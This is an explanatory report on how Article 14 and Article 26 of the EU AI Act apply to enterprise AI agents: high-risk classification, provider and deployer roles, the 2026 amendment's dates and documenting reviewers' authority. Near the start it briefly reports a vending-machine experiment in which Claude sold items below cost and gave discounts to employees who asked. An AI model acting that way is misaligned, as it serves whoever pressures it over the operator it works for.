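# Human oversight of enterprise AI agents under Article 14 of the EU AI Act: documenting what reviewers may decide

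## What Article 14 requires, of whom and from when

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for developing, selling and using AI systems. It bans nine practices and sets its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Article 14 requires whoever makes a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. These people must be able to understand the system, watch it, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither duty applies yet. For the uses that the Act lists by name, including recruitment and credit scoring, both start on 2 December 2027.

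Oversight is easiest to picture when a system only advises. The system scores a loan application, and nothing happens to the applicant until a clerk reads the score and decides. An AI agent carries out the next step itself, such as sending the rejection, moving the money or changing the record, so a person who looks an hour later may have nothing left to decide.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains why this makes the usual controls less effective. Agents can work faster than anyone can follow, and several may work together. An automatic shutdown helps only if somebody foresaw the event that should trigger it. A rollback needs an earlier safe state to return to, and some actions leave none. The paper opens with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted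 its stock to what staff wanted, but it also kept selling metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. The business lost money, even though a supervisor checking the sales one at a time could have approved most of them.

Requiring a person to approve every action may not satisfy even the letter of Article 14. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement as meeting the letter of the article "while defeating its purpose". But Article 14(1) includes the word "effectively", and a reviewer who clicks through several hundred requests a day is not obviously providing effective oversight.

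On 16 November 2026, two bodies that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, jointly issued the Ethics Advice Mechanism statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the statement's abstract calls for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The statement is advisory and does not change the Act.

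### Providers, deployers, agents and reviewers

The Act assigns most of its duties to two roles defined in Article 3, the provider and the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a bank buys a recruitment agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the agent for its own staff, it can be both, because "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use. The Act also covers companies outside the EU when the system's output is used in the Union. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the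 Act, shows that the 2026 amendment did not change either definition.

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product safety component, and CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of sensitive uses. Because classification depends largely on the provider's intended use, the same technology can be high-risk in one job and not in another. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. A customer-service agent that answers questions and issues refunds is normally not high-risk, unless it feeds into decisions on credit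 or insurance.

"AI agent" has no legal definition. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated answer on the European Commission's help site for the Act, says that people use the term loosely but broadly agree on a core meaning: an agent takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it in ways that may affect those surroundings, for instance by calling other software. The Commission says that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent that qualifies as high-risk therefore falls under Article 14 like any other high-risk system. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

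Nannini and colleagues describe an agent more fully, as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools such as databases and browsers, completes intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. They regard the Act's lack of a definition as deliberate, because the legislature chose to regulate systems rather than particular ways of building them. The July 2026 amendment added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a new Annex XIV. This list of codes sets out which types of system a certification body may assess, and no duty for deployers depends on it.

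In this report, "reviewers" are the people the Act calls "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

### The five paragraphs of Article 14

Article 14(1), the first of five paragraphs in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, sets out the basic duty. Providers must design and develop high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively during the period of use. This duty therefore covers the screen on which a reviewer sees the agent's work. Testing before release, however thorough, is not enough to meet the duty, because effective oversight must be possible for as long as the agent is in use.

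Human oversight under Article 14(2) must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Ordinary commercial loss is not on that list, so the vending machine's deficit would not have been an Article 14 problem. The risks covered include those from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. The Act's definition of such misuse extends to interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems", which matters for an agent that takes requests from other agents.

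Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Autonomy here is a matter of degree. Nannini and colleagues describe a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that complete long chains of steps alone, and an agent further along that range calls for stronger measures, other things being equal. The measures come in two kinds, and a provider may rely on either or both:

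- Measures that the provider builds into the system before sale, where this is technically feasible. A payment agent might have a spending ceiling that it has no means of raising.
- Measures that the provider identifies before sale and leaves to the deployer. The provider might specify that a person at the customer's company reads every rejection letter before it goes out.

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that gives reviewers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column of the table below applies each ability to an invented recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and sends rejection emails.

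| Point | What the reviewer must be able to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot faults and unexpected behaviour | The recruiter knows that the agent reads scanned CVs badly, and notices when it rejects forty of them in a row |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces | The recruiter reads a borderline CV before looking at the agent's ranking |
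| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 is a position among the applicants, not an 80% chance of success in the job |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter puts a rejected candidate back on the shortlist |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter halts the agent halfway through a batch, and the unsent emails stay unsent |

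Points (d) and (e) are the hardest to apply to agents. Overriding an output means replacing it with the reviewer's own decision, which is always possible with a recommendation because it has no effect until someone follows it. When the output is an action, reversing it means undoing something that has already happened. The recruiter can restore a candidate to the shortlist but cannot unsend an email. A safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm, is also harder to find for an agent. For example, an agent that halts after debiting one account and before crediting another is not in a safe state.

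Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to achieve with agents, because people must be able to follow the system's behaviour in real time and it must be technically possible to halt or reverse its actions. They are right about the difficulty, but that doesn't mean the requirement lapses whenever an action is irreversible. Point (d) covers disregarding and overriding as well as reversing, and a provider can preserve those abilities by making the agent wait for a decision before it takes an irreversible step. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" allows some leeway in low-stakes cases, but it would be strange to read it as allowing the most leeway where mistakes are permanent.

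Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which few enterprises run. An example is a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

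### Where the word "authority" occurs

Article 14 uses the word "authority" only in the special rule on biometric matches. Article 14(4), which covers every high-risk system, requires that reviewers be "enabled" to override and stop the system. A provider can satisfy this requirement with a working stop button, even if the reviewer's employer doesn't allow anyone to press it.

Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets the general duty. It requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority that the task calls for, and those people must also have the "necessary support". The Act does not define authority in this sense, but in plain terms it is the power to reject, change, reverse or stop what the agent does. Article 26(2) on its own does not require deployers to document that power.

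Recital 73 connects the two provisions. A recital explains the reasons for an EU law and creates no duty of its own, though courts use recitals to interpret the articles. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page has the full text. According to the recital, the provider should identify suitable oversight measures before sale. Where appropriate, those measures should guarantee that the system has built-in limits it cannot override, that it responds to its human operator, and that reviewers have the necessary competence, training and authority. The last item is an odd task for a provider, who cannot hire or promote a customer's staff. But a provider can build controls that match distinct levels of authority, and state in the instructions for use what a reviewer must have the power to decide. For biometric matches, the two people who check a match may come from different organisations,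 one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log entry for each check could be enough.

Article 14 is mainly a design duty on providers, while Article 26(2) is a staffing duty on deployers. Article 16(a), which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the consolidated text, makes the provider responsible for meeting the whole group of technical requirements that includes Article 14. Suppose a provider ships an agent with a reliable stop function, but the deployer forbids reviewers to use it without a manager's signature, which takes a day to get. The provider has probably done its part, and the deployer has a problem under Article 26(2). If instead the reviewer is a senior manager with full authority from the company, but the software cannot interrupt the agent, the failure is the provider's.

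How far deployers must implement the provider's oversight measures is open to argument. Providers must specify the measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as placing no duty on deployers to implement them. Article 26 seems stricter than that. Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take technical and organisational measures so that they use the system according to its instructions. Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", a phrase that makes little sense if implementation is optional. Since these rules do not apply yet, no court has settled the point, and a cautious deployer will treat the measures as binding.

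Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that its use, even in line with the instructions, may present a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must suspend it and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance. Somebody in the organisation therefore needs the power to suspend the system, which a reviewer who can only add comments to a log does not have.

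### The dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and sets these starting dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
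| Uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to recital 40 of the amendment, legislators moved the date because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. Material from before the summer of 2026, such as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* from March, often has the old date.

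Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the amendment ties this exemption to the type and model, so further copies of an unchanged design are also exempt. Few enterprise agents are likely to stay exempt for long, because their makers often replace the underlying model and add tools, and any such change could count as significant.

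The date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities appears in the paragraph about systems already on the market. The more natural reading is that it is a final date for those older systems, although the law firm Cooley lists it as a new deadline for all systems intended for public authorities. A supplier of a new agent to a public body should not count on having until 2030.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Its list of changes skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, and the Commission's consolidated copy of Article 14 marks no passage as new or amended. But the amendment does affect how far Article 14 applies to some regulated products. Machinery now falls outside the Act's direct high-risk requirements, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.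 For other regulated products, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where sector law already protects people at least as well. This power does not cover Article 26.

The amendment did soften Article 4, on AI literacy, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. According to Recital 8 of the amendment, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and weighed on smaller companies in particular. Article 4 already applies, and it covers deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. The more specific competence and training requirements that Article 26(2) sets for reviewers of high-risk systems still stand, as the law firm Lewis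 Silkin (2026) points out. General awareness training may be enough for an office that uses a writing assistant, but from December 2027 it will not be enough for the person who oversees a recruitment agent.

The amendment also widened the list of subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Article 96 now lists Article 26 as well as the technical requirements, which include Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), from May, cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements and duties to later guidelines. The Commission must issue its guidelines on the overlap with product-safety law by 1 August 2027, but the amendment sets no deadline for those on Articles 14 and 26.

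## Deciding whether an agent is high-risk and who counts as its provider

A hypothetical employer receives 3,000 job applications a month. It buys a general-purpose agent platform for office work and configures it to screen the applications. Each month the agent ranks the applicants, books interviews with 600 and sends rejections to the other 2,400. Before planning oversight, the employer needs to know whether the agent is high-risk and whether the employer itself counts as the provider. If both are true, the employer has the design duties of Article 14 as well as the staffing duty of Article 26(2).

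The main guidance on whether an agent is high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide to the draft, the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But market surveillance authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading, so an enterprise that departs from it should write down its reasons.

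### The test in order

The test consists of five questions:

1. Is the software an AI system? If not, the Act does not apply to it.
2. What is its intended purpose?
3. Does that purpose bring it under Annex I or Annex III? If neither, it is not high-risk.
4. If it comes under Annex III, does it meet one of the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3)?
5. Does it profile people? If so, no exemption is available.

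Most agents clearly count as AI systems. Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions, and an agent that runs on a language model does that. A script that sends back any form with an empty field is probably not an AI system, because it only follows rules that a programmer wrote.

The provider defines the intended purpose through the instructions for use, sales and promotional material, other statements and the technical documentation (Article 3(12)). In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission applies this to products with many possible uses. If a vendor presents its platform as suitable for work of all kinds and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the platform counts as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's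 advertisements show the platform sorting CVs. The provider must classify the platform before sale, so the classification does not depend on whether any customer has used it that way yet (paragraph 78).

Annex I covers regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An agent comes under it only if the agent is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. Few office agents come close to meeting these conditions. The European Union narrowed this route to high-risk status in July 2026. Under the new Article 6(1a), software that serves only user assistance, efficiency, automation, convenience or similar ends unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)). For example, an agent that stops a lift when a sensor suggests a fault is a safety component,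 but one that only answers tenants' questions about the lift is not.

Annex III matters far more to enterprises. Its list of uses is exhaustive (paragraph 65), so an agent can work in a sensitive area, such as employment, without being high-risk. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal; task allocation based on personal traits or behaviour; and performance monitoring.

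The European Commission reads "evaluate candidates" broadly in paragraph 254. A system meets this description if its scores or shortlists appreciably influence the hiring decision, even if it does not make that decision itself. The employer's agent ranks all 3,000 applicants and then acts on the ranking, so it clearly falls within point 4(a).

### Exemptions and profiling

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that serve an Annex III use but do not materially influence the decision. A system needs to meet only one of the article's four conditions. The examples below come from the draft or are adapted from it to fit hiring.

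| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Checking a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register | Scoring or ranking applications |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a recruiter's finished assessment | Replacing the assessment with a substantially different one |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing last year's hiring with anonymised data | Proposing outcomes for live applications |
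| (d) A preparatory task | Converting CVs into a common file format | Recommending a decision on a particular applicant |

The Commission wants authorities to read these conditions narrowly. It also rules out any separate assessment of risk (paragraph 88), so a provider whose system meets none of the conditions cannot argue that the system is harmless.

A provider that claims an exemption must document its assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. Under paragraph 115, the assessment should describe the system's purpose, explain why it falls within Annex III, state which exemption condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The July amendment shortened the registration entry but kept both duties. The provider and deployer of an exempt system do not have to meet the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26. A deployer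 that buys a product claimed to be exempt can look it up in the database. A market surveillance authority can fine a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. Paragraph 110 defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no judgement about them. A system that looks like a quality check can still involve profiling. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that searches for inconsistent hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles the recruiters rather than the applicants.

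The recruitment agent cannot qualify for an exemption. Ranking applicants is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task, and the agent profiles applicants by using their personal data to judge how well each one suits the job.

### Adding a reviewer or splitting the agent

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, having a recruiter confirm each rejection does not lower the agent's class, because the intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant". Human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not exempt them. In paragraph 71, the European Commission allows human involvement one indirect role, which is to help a provider show that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. The division of labour supports an exemption if recruiters read every CV and the software only converts the files, but an approval button on a ranking agent does not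 support one.

The employer also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the work between several agents. It might use one agent to rank applicants, another to send rejections and a third to book interviews. The draft lists a standalone interview scheduler as an example of an exempt system. But under paragraph 75, linked systems count as one when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and the Commission expressly extends this to agents that work through linked actions. The three agents together are therefore one high-risk system.

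Paragraph 76 allows an exemption for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed or structure outputs that materially influence an individual case. A company-wide calendar tool into which a recruiter types candidates' names has a good case for exemption. The case is less clear if the tool takes the names directly from the ranking agent. The tool still does not influence who is selected, which favours an exemption under paragraph 76, but paragraph 90 denies exemptions to a system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". It is safer to treat the calendar tool as part of the high-risk system, because a reviewer who corrects the ranking will also need to correct the bookings that follow from it.

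### Two agents outside the high-risk class

An agent that resets employees' passwords is not high-risk, which becomes clear at the third question of the test. It is an AI system, but ordinary IT support appears in neither annex, so its provider needs no exemption and has nothing to register. The agent would still not be high-risk if it confirmed an employee's identity by comparing their face with a stored image, because the Commission puts one-to-one verification outside the high-risk class (paragraph 136). It could become high-risk if the provider added a function that reports on employees' behaviour to their managers, since point 4(b) covers monitoring and evaluating workers.

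Under paragraph 12, a platform that the vendor markets for every use counts as high-risk. If the company runs its password agent on such a platform, then on a literal reading it is deploying a high-risk system to reset passwords. The Commission is unlikely to want this result. Until the final guidelines settle the point, a vendor can avoid the problem by selling the password function as a separate product with a clearly limited purpose.

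An agent that only reads balance sheets and recommends credit limits for corporate customers is a closer case, but it is not high-risk (paragraph 74). Point 5(b) of Annex III covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. The Commission also excludes checks on an owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit.

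Sole traders are harder to classify because paragraph 73 counts them as natural persons even in their business dealings, but the example beneath it excludes a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business if the system uses only business data. A lender that wants to avoid the question can limit the agent to registered companies and send all other applications to staff.

### When the customer becomes the provider

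A customer is normally only a deployer, but Article 25(1), whose current text is on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, makes it the provider in three situations:

- **Rebranding:** the customer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The two companies can agree by contract to allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification:** the customer changes a high-risk system in a way that the provider's original assessment did not foresee, and the change affects its compliance or alters its purpose.
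- **Repurposing:** the customer changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems.

The boundary between configuring an agent and modifying it is unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, notes that the Commission's AI Office is still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. Entering a vacancy's criteria in settings the vendor supplies for that purpose looks like ordinary use. Retraining the model on the employer's own past hiring decisions looks more like a substantial modification, unless the vendor planned for it in its assessment.

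For the recruitment agent, the answer depends mainly on the purpose that the vendor has stated:

| What the vendor's material provides | Platform as sold | Provider of the recruitment agent | What the vendor owes the employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruitment is a named use | High-risk | Vendor | A compliant system with instructions for use |
| Use for all kinds of work, with no consistent exclusion of high-risk uses | High-risk, on the Commission's draft reading | Vendor, on the same reading | The same |
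| Another use only, such as customer service, with no ban on high-risk conversion | Not high-risk | Employer, by repurposing | Cooperation under Article 25(2) |
| A clear and consistent ban on high-risk uses | Not high-risk | Employer, by repurposing | No cooperation under Article 25(2) |

A vendor that markets its platform for any use may well deny that it is the provider. If it never regarded the platform as high-risk, it will not have written instructions on human oversight or carried out a conformity assessment, the check that a provider must complete before sale. It could also argue that the repurposing rule covers any system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and that nobody had classified the platform that way. The Commission's draft reading favours the employer, who has not changed the platform's purpose if the vendor's own material already covers the employer's use. But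 the draft is not binding, and even if the employer won the argument, its agent would still not be compliant.

The employer is worst off if the vendor has clearly banned high-risk uses. When a customer becomes the provider, Article 25(2) normally obliges the original vendor to cooperate. In July 2026 the European Union specified that this includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to ensure that reviewers can halt the agent in a safe state, but would have no right under Article 25(2) to learn what happens inside the platform when they do.

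Article 25(4) may help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, with no exception for vendors that ban high-risk use. But a vendor that bans the use is unlikely to sign, so an employer should settle the agreement before it configures anything, or choose another platform.

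The employer may also be a provider under the ordinary definition, even if Article 25 does not apply. If the platform is closer to a toolkit, and the employer writes the agent's instructions, chooses its model and connects it to the company's databases, the employer has arguably developed a new AI system and put it into service under its own name. Whether it becomes the provider this way or through Article 25, the employer takes on the provider's duties under Article 16. These include technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which the provider of a recruitment system carries out itself.

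The provider's identity can also determine who supervises it. Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office generally supervises a provider if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose AI model it is built on, with exceptions for several sectors. An employer outside that group is still supervised by its national authority.

### Agents already in use

An agent in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Paragraph 449 of the draft guidelines still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, because the Commission wrote it before the amendment to Article 111(2) took effect.

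It is not obvious which starting date counts for a repurposed platform. Recital 39 of the amendment uses the date when the provider first sold a copy of the high-risk system or put one into use. Suppose the vendor launched its platform in 2026 and clearly banned its use for recruitment, but the employer began using it to screen applicants in January 2028. The better reading is that no high-risk system existed until January 2028, so the employer cannot rely on the vendor's earlier date. If the vendor had sold the platform for recruitment since 2026 and had not changed its design, a customer that bought it in January 2028 would still benefit from the 2026 date.

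The Act does not define a significant change, but recital 177 treats it as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A change in what the agent may do without approval could qualify, for example if it used to draft rejections for a recruiter and now sends all 2,400 itself. An employer that wants to rely on Article 111(2) should keep a dated description of the agent as it was before 2 December 2027, covering its model, its tools and the actions it could take without approval.

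## What the law requires to be written down about reviewers

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires reviewers to have authority, but no article requires a company to keep a register of reviewers or a list of the decisions each may take. The Act has no name for a document that states which reviewer may take which decision, and within what limits, so this report calls it an "authority record".

The Act imposes several narrower documentation duties that relate to oversight. For the uses listed in Annex III, they all start on 2 December 2027.

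| Provision | Who must act | What it requires about oversight | Does it cover a reviewer's authority? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Provider | An assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, and details of how people monitor and control it | Not for named people, though the provider can state what powers a reviewer needs |
| Article 13(3)(d), instructions for use | Provider | A description of the oversight measures, including technical help with interpreting the output | Only if the provider includes it |
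| Article 17(1)(m), accountability framework | Provider | The responsibilities of management and staff for quality management | No, unless the reviewers are the provider's own staff, and then only their responsibilities |
| Article 26(2) and (3), assignment of oversight | Deployer | Reviewers with authority, but no particular document | The authority must exist, in whatever form the deployer chooses |
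| Article 26(7) and (11), information duties | Deployer | Notice to workers, and to people about whom the system helps make decisions | No |
| Article 27(1)(e), fundamental rights impact assessment | Some deployers | A description of how the deployer implements the oversight measures | Not expressly, but it is hard to leave out |

### The provider's documents

The provider draws up the technical documentation before sale and keeps it up to date, to show the authorities that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, including Article 14. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret its output. Point 3 requires detailed information on the system's monitoring, functioning and control, including the oversight measures. The provider must also describe the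 deployer's user interface, so an inspector can check the documented stop control against the actual one.

For the recruitment agent, a useful entry would explain why a recruiter must be able to hold rejections before they go out, how the agent waits for the decision, and what happens to a batch that the recruiter stops partway through. It could also specify the powers a reviewer needs for the measure to work, though it would not name any recruiter, because the vendor doesn't know whom its customers employ.

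Small companies may present all this in a shorter, simplified format. In July 2026 the European Union extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but have fewer than 750 employees. The Commission has yet to establish the form they must use, which must still cover the elements of Annex IV.

Customers do not normally see the technical documentation, but they do receive the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures under Article 13(3)(d). The instructions matter more for reviewer authority than anything else the provider writes, because Article 26(1) obliges the customer, as deployer, to use the system according to them. Suppose the instructions limit access to the review screen to recruiters who are allowed to restore rejected candidates, and tell the customer to keep a current list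 of those recruiters. The customer must then keep the list, even though the Act alone does not require one. Customers should look for such clauses before signing.

Article 26(3) lets the employer decide how to carry out the provider's measures. The employer can keep the list in its personnel software rather than on the vendor's form, or give the power only to team leaders, as long as the measure still works. But it would be hard to argue that the employer can do without the list.

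Some instructions will be too vague. If a vendor tells customers only to ensure appropriate human oversight, they have nothing to implement. The vendor has probably breached Article 13, which requires instructions to be complete and clear as well as concise.

The third document is the provider's quality management system, which Article 17 requires as written policies, procedures and instructions. It must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for everything on the article's list, such as risk management, testing, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. This is the closest the Act comes to a general duty to write down who does what, but it concerns the provider's own organisation. For example, the provider has to record who is responsible for testing a new version of the agent, but not what a customer's recruiter may decide.

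An employer that has become the provider, for instance by repurposing a customer-service platform, needs its own accountability framework. That framework will probably include reviewers if they report incidents or supply monitoring data. But Article 17(1)(m) covers responsibilities, not powers, so a framework can make a recruiter responsible for spotting unfair rejections without allowing her to reverse them.

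Under Article 17(2), providers implement the quality system in proportion to their size. Since July 2026, all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies may also comply with parts of it in a simplified way. Before then, only the very smallest firms had this option. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of Article 17, including the accountability framework, by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. Under Article 18, a provider must keep the technical and quality management documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

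### The deployer's documents

Article 26 mostly requires deployers to take actions and seldom to document them. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, lists four oversight tasks for deployers, none of which is producing a document: operating the system according to its instructions, implementing the oversight measures, checking the input data, and suspending use when risks or malfunctions arise. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs, which record what happened but not who was entitled to decide it.

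Two paragraphs of Article 26 require deployers to inform people, but an employer could satisfy both without mentioning a reviewer. Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system on them. National labour law largely determines the procedure. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, Article 26(11) covers job applicants, who are not yet workers. It requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system.

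Data protection law often fills part of the gap. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must assess the impact of high-risk processing of personal data before it begins, and must describe the safeguards in that assessment. The GDPR lists systematic profiling that leads to decisions with significant effects on people as one such case, so the employer will almost certainly need an assessment for its recruitment agent. Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they prepare it. For many private employers, this assessment will be the first official document that describes what their reviewers do.

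### Who owes a fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess, before first use, how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights. It applies only to Annex III systems, and not to those used in critical infrastructure. The duty falls on these deployers:

- bodies governed by public law, such as a ministry or a public university
- private entities that provide public services, for which recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples
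- any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness (point 5(b) of Annex III) or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance (point 5(c))

This list does not include ordinary private companies that use recruitment agents. A private bank must carry out an assessment for an agent that scores loan applicants, but not for one that screens job applicants.

Public bodies and providers of public services must carry out an assessment for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. A city-owned water utility governed by public law therefore needs one for a recruitment agent, but not for an agent that is a safety component of its water supply. Read literally, the Act also requires an assessment when a private hospital that provides public healthcare uses a recruitment agent, even though hiring is not itself the public service. The hospital could argue that the duty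 should cover only systems it uses in caring for patients, but the text contains no such limit.

The assessment's six parts cover the deployer's processes, the period and frequency of use, the groups of people affected, the specific risks to them, human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise. The oversight part, Article 27(1)(e), must describe "the implementation of human oversight measures" in line with the provider's instructions.

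The word "implementation" matters because a sentence such as "a credit officer reviews every refusal" only repeats the measure from the vendor's instructions. A description of how the bank implements it would naturally include which officers review refusals, at what point, and whether they can approve a loan the agent has refused. The text does not require names, and job roles would probably be enough. The last part of the assessment, on what happens if things go wrong, must include the arrangements for internal governance and complaints, so the bank will also have to describe who handles a borrower's objection.

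A deployer may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, or on one that the provider has carried out. Such an assessment helps describe risks but is much less useful for describing oversight, because a provider cannot know how a particular bank has arranged its review team. The deployer must also update the information when any element changes, for example if the bank takes away its credit officers' power to overrule the agent.

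After completing the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits a filled-out template. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a European Commission announcement of 16 November 2026, introduced a draft of that template. The AI Office developed the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. It follows the structure of Article 27(1), so its treatment of oversight corresponds to point (e), on how the deployer puts the provider's measures into practice. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need an assessment and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, so the questions may still change, and a deployer that wants to start early should work from the wording of point (e). Deployers will have to use the final template, and an online version will be on the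 Act's information platform.

The July amendment also made duplication easier to avoid. Where a data protection impact assessment already meets part of Article 27, the deployer may refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the Article 27 assessment. For example, a bank that has properly described its credit officers' powers in the first assessment can reuse that description in the second.

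### Who may demand the documents

The national market surveillance authority can demand documents and information on compliance from both providers and deployers, and can inspect them unannounced. These powers come mainly from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. The AI Act extends them to deployers, and Article 26(12) obliges deployers to cooperate. For systems that banks use in their financial services, the authority is normally the financial supervisor.

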